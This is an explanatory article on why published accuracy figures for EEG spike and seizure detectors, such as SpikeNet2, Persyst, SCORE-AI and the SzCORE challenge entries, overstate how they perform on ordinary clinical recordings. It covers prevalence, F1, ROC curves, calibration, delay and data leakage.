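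Many doctors find this hard. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight problems of this kind. Between 65 and 93 percent of participants got each problem wrong, and the physicians did not score significantly better than the students. None of the physicians gave neurology as their specialty, but EEG readers probably have the same difficulty. A reader who knows only that a detector has "90 percent sensitivity" may think that a mark is 90 percent likely to be right.

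The same effect applies to seizures within a recording. Suppose the detector from the 72-hour example keeps its sensitivity of 83 percent and its 6 false positives per 24 hours wherever it runs. In a patient with 12 seizures a day, it finds 10, so its PPV is 63 percent and its F1 is 0.71. In a patient at home with one seizure every ten days, it makes 60 false positives for every seizure that occurs, so its PPV is about 1 percent and its F1 about 0.03. An F1 from recordings chosen for their many seizures is therefore a poor guide to how the detector will perform in patients who seldom have one.

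Sensitivity and specificity are more stable. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating them as fixed properties of a test, but acknowledges that study design and the population can shift them. These shifts can be large in EEG. Restless patients on a full ward produce more muscle artifact, and therefore more false positives, than patients in a quiet laboratory.

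A more general problem with F1 is that it weighs a missed seizure and a false positive equally. A detector that found only two of the six seizures, with four false positives, would have an F1 of 0.33, almost the same as the 0.34 of the detector that found five with 18 false positives, but a nurse waiting for alerts would not consider the two interchangeable. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 32 measures and found that only F1 failed both of its main requirements. A model with the correct probabilities does not always get the best F1, and F1 does not properly account for the different consequences of misses and false positives.

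Van Calster and colleagues also object that F1 ignores true negatives, which usually matter in medicine. This seems to conflict with the SzCORE rules, which avoid true negatives on purpose. The objection holds for whole recordings, because a hospital can count the patients without spikes and needs to know how many of them the detector will wrongly flag. For seizures within a recording, there are no comparable negatives to count, but the number of false positives per 24 hours serves much the same purpose by using the recording's length instead. Sensitivity and this rate together describe a detector's performance more clearly than F1 does.

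### ROC curves, thresholds and calibration

All these figures describe a detector at one detection threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity (vertical axis) against 1 − specificity (horizontal axis) at every possible threshold. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An area of 0.5 means the detector does no better than guessing, and an area of 1 means it separates positive and negative examples perfectly.

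The area under the ROC curve is the same whichever threshold a hospital uses. In the SzCORE challenge, one team entered a method called S4Seizure three times, changing only the threshold. The three versions had sensitivities of 30, 49 and 56 percent, with about 2, 7 and 13 false positives per 24 hours. They share one ROC curve and so have the same area, but ward staff would get six times as many false alarms from the third as from the first. The first two also have the same F1 score, 27 percent.

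A detector can have a high area under the ROC curve and still produce many false positives. Ma and colleagues describe a spike detector tested on 377 hours of video-EEG from three hospitals, with areas of 0.96 to 0.98. At 80 percent sensitivity, it made 0.16 to 0.31 false positives per minute, or about 230 to 450 per 24 hours. This is possible because only a small part of the curve matters in a long recording. When testers score by second, six half-minute false positives a day amount to 0.2 percent of the horizontal axis. Thresholds that produce fewer than that contribute at most 0.002 to the area, so two detectors with the same area can perform very differently at the thresholds a hospital would want to use.

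Some researchers call the area under the ROC curve misleading when events are rare. Van Calster and colleagues disagree. They argue that it correctly measures how well a model ranks positives above negatives, and that it was never meant to reflect the consequences of errors. But they also say that no value, however high, makes a model "useful". The common alternative, the area under a curve of positive predictive value against sensitivity, changes with prevalence, which makes it hard to compare across datasets.

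The ROC curve also doesn't measure calibration, which is the agreement between a detector's scores and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated detector, about 70 percent of the windows with a score of 0.7 contain a seizure. If a program divided all its scores by 100, a near-certain seizure would have a score below 0.01, but the ROC curve would not change because it depends only on how the windows are ranked.

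A hospital can use calibrated probabilities to set a threshold based on the harm of each type of error. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a 10 percent threshold, which implies accepting up to nine false positives for each true positive. If a hospital considered missing a recording with spikes nine times as bad as an unnecessary expert review, it would send every recording with a probability of 10 percent or more to an expert. This calculation fails if spikes are actually present in 1 percent or 40 percent of the recordings to which the detector assigns a probability of 10 percent.

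Training can easily distort the probabilities. Because seizures are rare, developers often discard most of the non-seizure EEG before training. Yin and Yin kept at most eight non-seizure windows for each seizure window. In the 72-hour example, non-seizure seconds outnumber seizure seconds by about 719 to 1. If a detector were perfectly calibrated on the 8-to-1 mixture and then ran on that recording without adjustment, a score of 0.5 would mean a true seizure probability of about 1 percent.

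A network can appear certain and still be wrong. Mohammadi and Zarei ran two detectors five times on the same recordings, each time with a random part of the network switched off, and counted how often the runs agreed. During false positives, on average 76 percent of one detector's runs indicated a seizure, as did 95 to 100 percent of the other's. Keeping only the detections with high agreement would have left most of these errors in place.

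### Measuring delay

Event-based scoring counts a seizure detected after five seconds the same as one detected after it has ended. This is a serious limitation for live alerts, because doctors treat a convulsive seizure that lasts five minutes as status epilepticus.

Delay is usually measured as the start time of the detector's first matching mark minus the onset time marked by experts, so it is negative when the detector's mark starts first. On unaltered recordings, Mohammadi and Zarei found median delays of 8 to 26 seconds for three of the four detectors. The fourth, EventNet, started its marks before the experts' onset in 62 percent of detected seizures on one dataset and 85 percent on another. An early mark may reflect a real change in the EEG, an imprecise estimate of the onset, or a detector that marks so much of the recording that a mark is already under way when the seizure begins.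 When Mohammadi and Zarei altered the signal slightly to provoke detections, up to 96 percent of one detector's hits came early and median leads reached three minutes, but these marks carried no information about the onset.

Researchers differ in how they handle early marks, those a detector places before seizure onset. Yin and Yin set every negative delay to zero and report an average delay of 2.03 seconds. The average was zero in most of their patients but nearly 25 seconds in one patient with 14 seizures. A median with its range, and a separate count of early marks, would describe these results better than a single average.

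Delay can also be measured only for seizures that are detected, so a detector that finds only the most obvious ones can appear fast. Delay therefore has to be reported with sensitivity. In one of Mohammadi and Zarei's tests, simulated noise from poor electrode contact reduced a detector's correct detections from 196 to 10. The median delay for those 10 was 24 seconds longer than before, but that figure alone would not have shown how many detections were lost.

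Finally, a detector can mark a seizure as starting earlier than it could have sent an alert. Yin and Yin's program smooths each score using the four-second window that follows, then moves the start of each event back by one window. A bedside version would have to wait for that later window to finish, so its alert would come at least 12 seconds after the recorded start. For live use, the relevant delay is the time from seizure onset until the alert reaches someone. Testers can measure it only by feeding the recording to the detector as it would arrive at the bedside.

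## How well do spike detectors work on ordinary clinical recordings?

Several research groups have built spike detectors that match experts in published tests. Most of those tests used recordings rich in spikes, or short pieces of EEG picked out beforehand. Most routine hospital EEGs contain no spikes, and detectors do much worse on them.

### SpikeNet2 and its false positives

SpikeNet2, which Li and colleagues published in 2025, is one of the best-documented spike detectors, and its code and data are public. The team used 17,812 EEGs from 13,523 patients, nearly all from two Boston hospitals. More than half were outpatient recordings, and about a third came from long-term monitoring or intensive care. Twenty-four experts from 18 institutions judged 32,433 possible spikes, each shown with 15 seconds of surrounding EEG, with a median of four votes per possible spike. The team also added about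 709,000 training examples that the experts had not judged individually, such as waves that closely resembled the labelled spikes.

The network looks at one second of EEG at a time and estimates the probability that it contains a spike. Its predecessor, SpikeNet1, did this well on selected events, but its developers did not test it on continuous recordings, where a detector also meets every blink, chewing movement and pointed sleep wave. Li and colleagues tackled this problem by retraining the new network on its own mistakes:

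1. They trained a first version on the labelled events.
2. They ran it over EEGs from patients whose reports said there were no spikes, moving the one-second window forward a quarter of a second at a time.
3. Wherever the score passed 0.8, they assumed that the network was wrong, labelled the window "not a spike" and added it to the training data.
4. They retrained the network, lowered the threshold to collect less confident mistakes, and repeated the process.

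After 11 rounds they had 52,836 of these difficult examples from 3,988 patients. The method relies on the original reports, so any real spike the readers had overlooked went into the training data as a non-spike. This could make the network slightly more likely to miss faint spikes.

The retraining raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.888 to 0.973 on 1,671 held-out events from the same hospitals, compared with 0.760 for SpikeNet1. Seven of 16 experts did better than SpikeNet2 on these events and nine did worse. With so few experts, the share who outperform the network is uncertain (95 percent confidence interval, 25 to 75 percent).

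The team counted false positives in 468 further EEGs whose reports mentioned no spikes. At the threshold where it finds 90 percent of true spikes, SpikeNet2 averaged 9 false positives per hour, and SpikeNet1 averaged 52. Over 24 hours, that is 216 false positives instead of 1,248. Before retraining, SpikeNet2's network had done worse than SpikeNet1 on a combined measure of sensitivity and false positives per hour, so the improvement seems to come from the retraining rather than the newer design.

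The effect of 9 false marks per hour depends on how often the patient has spikes. If a patient has 100 spikes an hour, the detector finds 90 of them and adds 9 false marks, so 91 percent of its marks are correct. If a patient has one spike an hour, only about 9 percent of the marks are correct. Li and colleagues call the false-mark rate "modest" and expect it to reduce the need for experts to check the marks, but this is hard to accept for patients with few spikes, whose diagnosis may depend on one or two marks among many. The 90 percent sensitivity was measured on spikes that at least six of eight experts had accepted, and the detector would probably find a smaller share of doubtful ones.

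Results from other hospitals were mixed. The Human Epilepsy Project recorded adults with newly diagnosed focal epilepsy, and three experts reviewed each EEG. On 3,296 events from these recordings, SpikeNet2 had an area under the curve of 0.942, compared with 0.979 for the older SpikeNet1. This may be because the team picked the non-spikes at random from stretches that no expert had marked. Few of these would have looked like spikes, so SpikeNet2's training to reject lookalikes would have given it little advantage.

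To decide whether a whole recording contains spikes, Li and colleagues run both networks over it and reduce their scores to 79 summary figures, such as the highest score and the number of windows above each threshold. A simple statistical model combines these into one probability. Its area under the curve was 0.958 on 1,000 Boston EEGs, half of them with spikes, and 0.995 on the 65 recordings left after the team excluded disputed cases. It was only 0.888 on the Human Epilepsy Project recordings, which came from patients much like those for whom a first EEG matters most.

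### Three other detectors

SCORE-AI classifies whole recordings and does not mark individual spikes. Tveit, Aurlien and colleagues designed it to separate normal from abnormal EEGs and to sort the abnormal ones into categories such as focal epileptiform activity (*Automated Interpretation of Clinical Electroencephalograms Using Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). According to NeurologyLive, the developers trained it on 30,493 routine EEGs and tested it on three sets of 100, 9,785 and 60 recordings. The commercial product autoSCORE is built on SCORE-AI.

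*Rewiring the brain*, a 2026 review, reports that in one of these tests SCORE-AI had a sensitivity of 86.7 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, compared with 93.3 and 73.3 percent for the consensus of three experts. These figures fit the set of 60 recordings if half the patients had epilepsy. In that case, SCORE-AI missed 4 of the 30 patients with epilepsy and wrongly flagged 3 of the 30 without it, while the experts missed 2 and wrongly flagged 8. The software's results are preferable if overdiagnosis is the main worry, but the numbers are small.

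In *Generalizability of electroencephalographic interpretation using artificial intelligence*, Mansilla, Tveit and colleagues (2024) then tested SCORE-AI on a different population of patients, recorded with different equipment. It again matched the experts, according to MDedge's *AI Matches Expert Interpretation of Routine EEGs*. This is stronger evidence than a test on the developers' own recordings, although Tveit and another author, Aurlien, work for Holberg EEG, which developed autoSCORE.

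A Dutch neural network did well on single spikes in *Expert level of detection of interictal discharges with a deep neural network* (Tjepkema-Cloostermans, Tannemaat and colleagues, 2025). Measured against the consensus of seven experts, it found 82.5 percent of spikes at a specificity of 99 percent, with fewer than 0.2 false positives per minute, as *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* reports. That still allows up to 12 false positives an hour, much like SpikeNet2. Persyst did worse on both measures in the same study, finding 64.6 percent of spikes at a specificity of 98 percent. However, the test set was small, with 22 EEGs that contained spikes and 28 that did not.

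vEpiNetV2, from Peking Union Medical College Hospital (PUMCH), uses video as well as EEG. One program finds the patient and the patient's face in the picture, others measure movements of the body, head and face, and a neural network combines these measurements with the EEG. A sharp wave that appears while the patient is chewing is more likely to be an artifact, and the video helps the network to recognise this.

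Its developers first reported results at a conference. Lin, Lu and colleagues (*A Multicenter Study of a Precise Automated Epileptiform Discharges Detection*, 2024) tested the model on 420 hours of raw recordings from 140 randomly selected patients at three hospitals. At 80 percent sensitivity, 71.4 percent of its detections were correct at PUMCH, where the training data came from, but only 47.4 and 41.0 percent were correct at the other two hospitals. The three hospitals contributed similar numbers of spikes, so rarer spikes cannot explain much of the drop. These percentages imply about 670 false positives at PUMCH and about 1,350 and 2,140 at the other two.

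The final version had more training data and a new step that removes faulty channels. Its developers tested it prospectively on 149 patients from the same three hospitals, with 377 hours of video-EEG and 9,232 spikes. Ma and colleagues report that performance was now similar across the hospitals, with an area under the curve of PPV against sensitivity of 0.76 to 0.78. At 80 percent sensitivity, the detector made roughly 10 to 19 false positives an hour. Over the whole test, this means between half and two-thirds of its marks were correct. At 95 percent sensitivity, adding the video removed 24 percent of the false positives.

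PUMCH's *Enhanced Efficiency and Precision* (2025) reports sensitivity and specificity above 90 percent. For a detector that judges four-second segments, a specificity of 90 percent would allow up to 90 false positives an hour, so the hourly rate is a much better guide to its performance. The recordings also had an unusually high average of 24 spikes an hour, and a larger share of the detector's marks would be wrong in patients with fewer spikes. Of these studies of research detectors, this one still comes closest to the conditions of long hospital recordings, because the team used raw recordings and collected them prospectively. More than ten Chinese hospitals now have the system for clinical trials.

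### Persyst on 484 routine EEGs

Cook and colleagues ran Persyst 15 on the routine EEGs recorded at the Walton Centre, a specialist neurology hospital in Liverpool, between June 2024 and February 2025. They did not select recordings for their content. The median recording length was 30 minutes and the median patient age was 38. Doctors had ordered 74 percent of the tests because they were unsure of the diagnosis, and only 15.5 percent of the patients already had a diagnosis of epilepsy. The final clinical reports described spikes in 53 of the 484 recordings, or 11 percent. Of the rest, 306 were normal and 125 were abnormal in some other way.

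The software counted as positive if it marked even one spike in the recording. Persyst has three preset sensitivity settings, of which medium is the default. The published percentages correspond to the following counts, in which NPV is the negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct:

| Setting | 53 EEGs with spikes: marked / missed | 431 EEGs without spikes: marked / unmarked | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | NPV |
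|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 24 / 29 | 57 / 374 | 45.3% | 86.8% | 29.6% | 92.8% |
| Medium (default) | 43 / 10 | 173 / 258 | 81.1% | 59.9% | 19.9% | 96.3% |
| High | 52 / 1 | 307 / 124 | 98.1% | 28.8% | 14.5% | 99.2% |

At the default setting, Persyst marked spikes in 216 recordings, but the clinicians had reported spikes in only 43 of those. Cook and colleagues conclude that about four in five of the spikes Persyst identifies are false positives. The figure applies to recordings rather than individual spikes, because the study did not check each mark. A recording counted as a true positive may contain several false marks beside the real spikes, or only false marks.

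None of the settings gives a reader much reason to trust a positive result. Even on the low setting, seven in ten positive results are false, and the software misses more than half of the recordings with spikes. The false-positive rate did not differ significantly by age, sex, previous diagnosis of epilepsy or other abnormalities, so the hospital could not easily avoid false positives by excluding certain patients.

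The published 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity, 77.6 to 84.6 percent, is too narrow. It has the width one would expect if all 484 recordings had contained spikes. Only 53 did, so the interval should run from about 69 to 89 percent.

### Why the results differ

A 2025 meta-analysis cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* pooled 93 datasets and found a sensitivity of 96 percent and a specificity of 97 percent. If Persyst had performed that well in Liverpool, about 80 percent of its positive results would have been correct, instead of 20 percent. The review warns that the pooled figures may be too optimistic, partly because some studies may have used EEG from the same patients for both training and testing. The figures also depend on the choice of recordings, the counting method and the software.

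Earlier tests of Persyst used selected recordings, and its results varied widely with the selection. Cook and colleagues list studies of whole recordings or half-hour extracts in which its specificity ranged from 3 to 88 percent. Both extremes come from sets of recordings unlike a normal outpatient list. The 3 percent figure comes from 60 recordings that all contained sharp waves, which were harmless in half of the recordings. Persyst marked spikes in 29 of the 30 patients without epilepsy. The 88 percent figure comes from half-hour extracts of 30 recordings from an epilepsy monitoring unit.

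Newer software has the same difficulty with people without epilepsy. *Epilepsy-IEDs* (Ao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on 141 EEGs, with a reported sensitivity of 84.6 percent and an area under the ROC curve of 0.966. The area fell to between 0.878 and 0.890 on held-out patients with epilepsy, and specificity was only 71.5 percent in a group without epilepsy.

Studies can also inflate sensitivity by choosing recordings with many spikes, because a detector has to find only one spike to mark a recording as positive. If a detector has a 50 percent chance of finding each spike and its misses are independent, it will mark 97 percent of recordings with five spikes but only half of those with one. This probably helps to explain why Persyst's sensitivity was 95 to 100 percent in comparable earlier studies but 81 percent in Liverpool.

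The rule that one mark makes a recording positive, however, lowers specificity. A 30-minute EEG contains 180 ten-second segments. If a detector correctly leaves 99.7 percent of spike-free segments unmarked and its errors occur at random, it will leave all 180 unmarked in only 58 percent of recordings. That is close to the 59.9 percent in Liverpool, so the same detector can have excellent specificity per segment and poor specificity per recording. In practice, errors tend to cluster because restless patients produce more of them than sleeping patients, so more recordings have no errors than this calculation suggests.

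SpikeNet2 would do badly under the same rule. At 9 false positives per hour, it would average 4.5 in a 30-minute recording, so it would leave few spike-free EEGs unmarked. SpikeNet2's second model avoids this by combining all the scores in a recording. A hospital using Persyst could get part of the benefit by requiring several marks before it treats a recording as positive, but it would then miss patients with a single spike. The Liverpool team did not test such a rule.

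Spikes were also rarer in Liverpool than in most test sets. If half the recordings had contained spikes, as in SpikeNet2's test on 1,000 Boston EEGs, Persyst's default setting would have had a PPV of 67 percent instead of 19.9 percent, with the same sensitivity and specificity.

The reference standard matters less here. The clinical reports surely missed some spikes, and a few of the 173 recordings counted as Persyst's false positives may contain real ones. But for even half of Persyst's positive results to be correct, 65 of those recordings would have to contain spikes that both the physiologist and the senior clinician missed. That would mean the hospital missed more recordings with spikes than it found. EEG readers often disagree, but they are unlikely to have missed that many.

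Some of the difference probably comes from the software. Persyst did worse than the Dutch network when both analysed the same recordings, and in Liverpool its area under the ROC curve for whole recordings was 0.764, lower than any of SpikeNet2's three results. That figure is probably slightly too low, because the team drew the curve from only three settings. Cook and colleagues tested only Persyst, so their study does not show how much better SpikeNet2 or SCORE-AI would do on the same 484 patients.

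### Can a negative result replace a reader?

Cook and colleagues consider Persyst a good way to rule out spikes in a whole recording, and suggest that clinicians could skip manual review of some EEGs in which it finds none. At the default setting, this would have let the Liverpool readers skip 268 of 484 recordings (55 percent). Ten of those contained spikes, so the hospital would have missed nearly one in five of its 53 EEGs with spikes.

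This is less safe than the NPV of 96.3 percent suggests. Since 89 percent of the recordings had no spikes, a program that never marked anything would have an NPV of 89 percent. Of the recordings Persyst left unmarked, 3.7 percent contained spikes, compared with 11 percent of all recordings. That reduction is useful but not enough to make a miss rare. In a clinic where 30 percent of EEGs contain spikes, the same software at the same setting would have an NPV of about 88 percent, meaning that about one in eight cleared recordings would contain spikes.

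The high setting is much better suited to this use. It would have cleared 125 recordings, about a quarter of the total, and missed one of the 53 with spikes. But this is weak evidence of safety, since the true miss rate could be as high as 10 percent. A hospital using this setting would also have to stop treating the marks as meaningful, because the software marks 71 percent of the recordings without spikes.

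Human readers miss spikes as well, so a detector doesn't need to be perfect to be acceptable. In the Boston study by Jing and colleagues, pairs of experts agreed on whether a recording contained any spikes only 81 percent of the time. A second expert might also have found no spikes in some of the ten recordings that Persyst missed in Liverpool. We can't tell from the Liverpool study, because its senior clinicians had already seen the physiologists' reports. A fairer comparison would have another expert read all 484 recordings without seeing any report, then count how many of the 53 that person missed.

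Detectors designed to judge whole recordings may be better at identifying those without spikes. *The future of epilepsy care in the United Kingdom*, a 2026 roadmap, proposes recording first EEGs in the community and using software to decide which ones need an expert. It describes SCORE-AI and SpikeNet as particularly suited to identifying EEGs without spikes. If SCORE-AI's sensitivity of 86.7 percent and specificity of 90 percent held in Liverpool, it would clear about 395 of the 484 recordings as free of spikes, including 7 of the 53 that contained them. It would miss fewer than Persyst's default setting and leave far fewer recordings to read, but it would still miss about one in eight of the patients whose EEG contained spikes. In the test that produced those figures, SCORE-AI had higher specificity than the experts but lower sensitivity, and sensitivity matters most when a program is used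 to clear recordings. The case for such a system is stronger where the alternative is a long wait or a reader with no specialist training.

If no one reads the recordings that a detector clears, abnormalities other than spikes will be missed too. The false-positive rates that Cook and colleagues report for different groups imply that Persyst marked 58 of the 125 EEGs that were abnormal for reasons other than spikes. The other 67 were among the 268 it would have cleared at the default setting. Some of these had only minor findings, such as slightly sharpened waves, but others had slow activity, which can be a sign of a brain lesion or encephalitis. Including the ten recordings that contained spikes, 77 of the 268 cleared EEGs, or 29 percent, had something in them that the clinicians had thought worth reporting.

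## Why do seizure detectors do worse on new patients than in published tests?

Seizure detectors, like spike detectors, do worse on new patients than in published tests. A review cited in *Real world testing and cost‐effectiveness analysis of subcutaneous EEG (REAL‐ASE)*, a trial protocol, found published sensitivities of 59 to 96 percent, with a median of 81 percent. The median false-positive rate was 0.3 per hour, or about 7 a day. When independent testers ran 28 detectors on patients the developers had never seen, none came close to combining that median sensitivity with that false-positive rate. The drop comes partly from the detectors themselves and partly from how recordings were chosen and scored in the published tests.

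### The SzCORE challenge

Between December 2024 and February 2025, 19 teams submitted 30 seizure-detection programs to a competition that Dan and colleagues ran at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. One program had a broken link and another crashed, which left 28. The organisers tested these on private recordings from the epilepsy monitoring unit of the Filadelfia epilepsy centre in Denmark, so no team could train on them. The recordings contained 398 seizures in 4,360 hours of scalp EEG from 65 patients. The patients' median age was 34, and eight were children. Some of the equipment was portable, so patients could move about. Three neurophysiologists marked the seizures independently and settled their disagreements by discussion.

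The winner, SeizureTransformer, had a sensitivity of 37 percent and a PPV of 29 percent, with 1.34 false positives per 24 hours. The average patient had six seizures in just under three days. At those rates, the detector would correctly mark about two of the six seizures and add four false marks.

Other programs found more seizures by marking far more of the recording. A version of HySEIZa reached a sensitivity of 72 percent with 29 false positives per 24 hours, and STORM reached 99 percent with 290. STORM did no better than a program that marks every second of every recording, which under the SzCORE rules would find every seizure with about 288 marks a day.

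Nearly all the teams had reported much better results on recordings of their own choosing. These are some of the larger and smaller gaps:

| Program | F1 reported by its developers | F1 in the challenge | Sensitivity | False positives per 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4Seizure v2 | 62–70% | 27% | 30% | 2 |
| EventNet | 22–52% | 14% | 60% | 20 |
| Channel-adaptive | 78% | 7% | 6% | 1 |
| ConvNet | 80–90% | 2% | 75% | 163 |
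| STORM | 76% | 2% | 99% | 290 |

The first preprint of *SzCORE as a benchmark* (Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues, 2025) reported higher scores from the same contest. It gave the winner an F1 of 43 percent and a PPV of 45 percent, compared with 32 and 29 percent in the published paper. The sensitivity did not change. The difference almost certainly comes from patients in whom a program marked nothing. The published paper counts their PPV as zero, while the preprint seems to have left them out of the average. Programs that mark very little lost the most. Channel-adaptive fell from 14 to 7 percent, while EventNet, which marks a lot, stayed at 14.

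The programs' scores varied widely between patients, which the averages don't show. On 15 of the 65 patients, the top five programs all scored zero, meaning that none of them correctly marked a single seizure. When Dan and colleagues ranked the programs separately for each patient, another version of HySEIZa had the best mean rank. SeizureTransformer, which had the best average score, came ninth, though the difference between those two could easily be due to chance. A hospital that used SeizureTransformer would therefore get useful output for some patients and nothing for others, and could not tell in advance which patients those would be.

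The missed seizures tended to be shorter than the detected ones, partly because many of the programs are designed to smooth their scores over time and discard brief events. Only one seizure was missed by all 28 programs, but this is weak evidence of good detection because several of them marked most of the recording as seizure.

For 91 percent of the false positives, fewer than a quarter of the 28 programs made the same mistake. Dan and colleagues infer that most false positives are specific to one program and do not come from artifacts that would fool any detector. They may be right, but this figure is weak evidence for it. Six programs, each with more than 150 false positives a day, produced roughly three-quarters of the total. Even if those six had always made the same mistakes, most false positives would still have been shared by fewer than a quarter of the programs, because six is less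 than a quarter of 28.

### Results from other monitoring units

Commercial packages aim for higher sensitivity. In 2021, Koren and colleagues compared packages that are now several versions out of date and found sensitivities of 68 to 81 percent in monitoring-unit recordings. The best F1 score that Dan and colleagues quote from that comparison is 44.1 percent, for encevis 1.7. With a sensitivity in that range, that score implies that about a third of its detections were correct.

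Dan and colleagues could reasonably call the challenge winner competitive with encevis when its F1 was 43 percent. At 32 percent it no longer is, and it found only about half as large a share of the seizures as the commercial packages did. Yet Dan and colleagues still write in the published paper's abstract that the best program surpassed earlier methods. The two studies used different patients, and Koren's scoring was slightly more lenient, so the evidence for either claim is weak.

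Monitoring units also rely on nurses and patients to report seizures, and a test can take that into account. *Automated spike and seizure detection* (Reus, 2023), a thesis from the Dutch epilepsy centre SEIN, compared the seizures listed in clinical reports with the combined record of software marks, nurses' live observations and patients' button presses. The software was Persyst, encevis or BESA, a German package. In this design, a detector improves the combined result only by finding seizures that neither the patient nor the nurse reported.

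The packages also differ in their inputs and user controls, which matter on a ward. Encevis uses the heart trace as well as the EEG. Persyst 13 gave users no control over seizure detection, whereas Persyst 14 lets them set thresholds for a seizure's duration and probability. *LookAroundNet* (Sverrisson and Guðmundsson, 2026) cites the seizure part of Reus's work for the view that software is still less precise and reliable than specialists.

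In a small study from Philadelphia, *An Implantable Device that Converses with Patients and Learns to Co-Manage Epilepsy*, Goldblum, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran detectors live on 13 adults in a monitoring unit, 11 of them with scalp electrodes. The detectors had already been validated elsewhere. Median sensitivity was 83 percent, but it again varied widely between patients, with the middle half ranging from 35 to 100 percent. The detectors made 0.58 false alarms per hour, or about 14 per 24 hours. The researchers used a phone app to ask patients about 58 of the detections as they happened. Patients confirmed 9 as seizures, rejected 22, were unsure about 10 and did not answer the rest.

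### Rarer seizures and selected clips

Some of the fall in F1 would happen even if a detector worked equally well everywhere. EventNet's results on four sets of recordings, all scored under the SzCORE rules, make this visible. The first three rows come from Sverrisson and Guðmundsson and the last from the challenge:

| Recordings | Seizures per 24 hours | Sensitivity | False positives per 24 hours | F1 |
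|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temple University test set | 89 | 54% | 28 | 59% |
| Siena, Italy | 8 | 59% | 9 | 52% |
| SeizeIT1, Leuven | 1 | 62% | 20 | 22% |
| Filadelfia, Denmark | 2 | 60% | 20 | 14% |

EventNet found a similar share of the seizures in all four places, and it made the most false positives where its F1 was highest. The main difference was how often seizures occurred. A detector with 60 percent sensitivity and 20 false positives per 24 hours would have a PPV of 73 percent at Temple's seizure rate and 6 percent at Filadelfia's. Seizure frequency does not fully explain the differences in F1, because Filadelfia had more seizures per day than Leuven but a lower F1.

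SeizureTransformer's sensitivity fell from 57 percent on the Temple recordings to 37 or 38 percent in Leuven and at Filadelfia. Its false positives also fell, from 19 per 24 hours to about 1. With its threshold fixed, it marked fewer events overall on the wards. A lower threshold might have recovered some of the missed seizures, but the contest tested only the setting each team submitted.

Temple's public collection has such a high seizure rate because of how its files were chosen. According to EPFL's *SzCORE framework for validation of epileptic seizure detection algorithms*, the curators searched a hospital archive for files that probably contained seizures, using clinical notes and the output of seizure-detection programs. The collection therefore probably over-represents seizures that older software could find. Because the files were selected this way and average only about ten minutes,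 detectors that use the collection are trained and tested on little of the sleeping, eating and walking about that fills most of a stay on a ward.

Scores from selected clips are also a poor guide to which detector is best. Dan and colleagues ranked the publicly available programs on several datasets and compared each ranking with the one from Filadelfia. The correlation was 0.82 for SeizeIT1, a set of continuous ward recordings, 0.73 for Siena, where the Italian team selected parts of longer recordings, and only 0.54 for Temple.

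The challenge set was more favourable to detectors than a normal ward, because every patient in it had at least one seizure visible in the EEG. Many people leave a monitoring unit without having had one, and any seizure a detector marks in their recordings is a false alarm.

Scoring detectors under common rules can reveal the problem even without recordings from a new hospital. *Benchmark of EEG-based seizure detection algorithms with SzCORE* describes an attempt to rebuild three published detectors and score them this way on public recordings. The rebuilt detectors still found more than 90 percent of the seizures, but only 10 to 40 percent of their marks were correct. These results differed greatly from those in the original papers.

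### The same patients in training and test data

Data leakage can also inflate a detector's test score. This happens when the training and test sets contain different recordings from the same patients. Each person's EEG has its own background rhythm, electrode placement and typical seizure, and a network can learn these along with the features that seizures share across patients. The patient-specific patterns can raise its score on the test set, but they don't help it detect seizures in new patients.

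The worst form of overlap between training and test data comes from cutting a recording into overlapping windows and assigning them at random to the two sets. Ma and colleagues describe a spike detector that a team built this way from recordings of 11 children. It had an accuracy of 87 percent on one-second windows in tenfold cross-validation, which trains on nine-tenths of the windows, tests on the remaining tenth and repeats until every window has been tested. Each window overlaps at least the one before it and the one after it, and each of those neighbours has a 90 percent chance of being in the training set. So about 99 percent of the test windows share part of their signal with a labelled window from the training set.

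EPFL asks developers to put all of a patient's recordings in either the training data or the test data, so that the detector is tested on new patients. With few patients, developers can train on all but one, test on the one left out and repeat this for each patient. For a detector meant for a single patient, they may train on that patient's recordings, but only on those made before the test recording, because later ones would not exist yet when the detector was used on a ward.

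Leakage and selection also affect reviews that pool published results. The 2025 meta-analysis reports a sensitivity of 96 percent, a specificity of 97 percent and an area under the ROC curve of 0.99. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* warns that the pooled studies counted different things and balanced seizure and non-seizure examples differently, and that many tested only on data from their own source. A specificity of 97 percent is excellent when a detector classifies whole recordings, but when it classifies five-second windows, it means more than 500 false detections a day, so an average over both has no clear meaning for a ward.

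### Few patients to learn from

EPFL knows of only four public collections of scalp EEG with marked seizures that include at least ten people and 100 hours. The largest, from Temple University Hospital, has 675 people, and the others have 42, 23 and 14. Mohammadi and Zarei report that SeizeIT1, the collection with 42, is no longer available. Fifteen of the 20 distinct methods in the challenge were trained on recordings from Temple, a single hospital. According to Sverrisson and Guðmundsson, trained undergraduates marked the seizures in those recordings.

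Small collections also make it easy to get striking results. In *Explainable AI-Enhanced Ensemble Protocol*, Rehman and Mun (2026) report 95 percent sensitivity with no false alarms, but they measured sensitivity on six patients from CHB-MIT, the Boston collection of children's recordings. They did avoid leakage between patients by testing each one with models trained only on the others.

Rehman and Mun got the 95 percent figure by training five kinds of model and counting, for each patient, the one that found the most seizures without a false alarm. One model was best for four of the patients and another for the remaining two. Nobody could make that choice on a ward, because it requires knowing where the seizures are. The best single model had a sensitivity of 92 percent.

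The evidence for zero false alarms also has a problem. Rehman and Mun measured false alarms on 13 other children from the collection, whom they describe as having no annotated seizures. This is surprising, because the hospital had taken these children off their medication and recorded them to characterise their seizures, and the collection contains 198 seizures. If any of the 13 did have seizures, the program missed them all, because it raised no alarms in these children.

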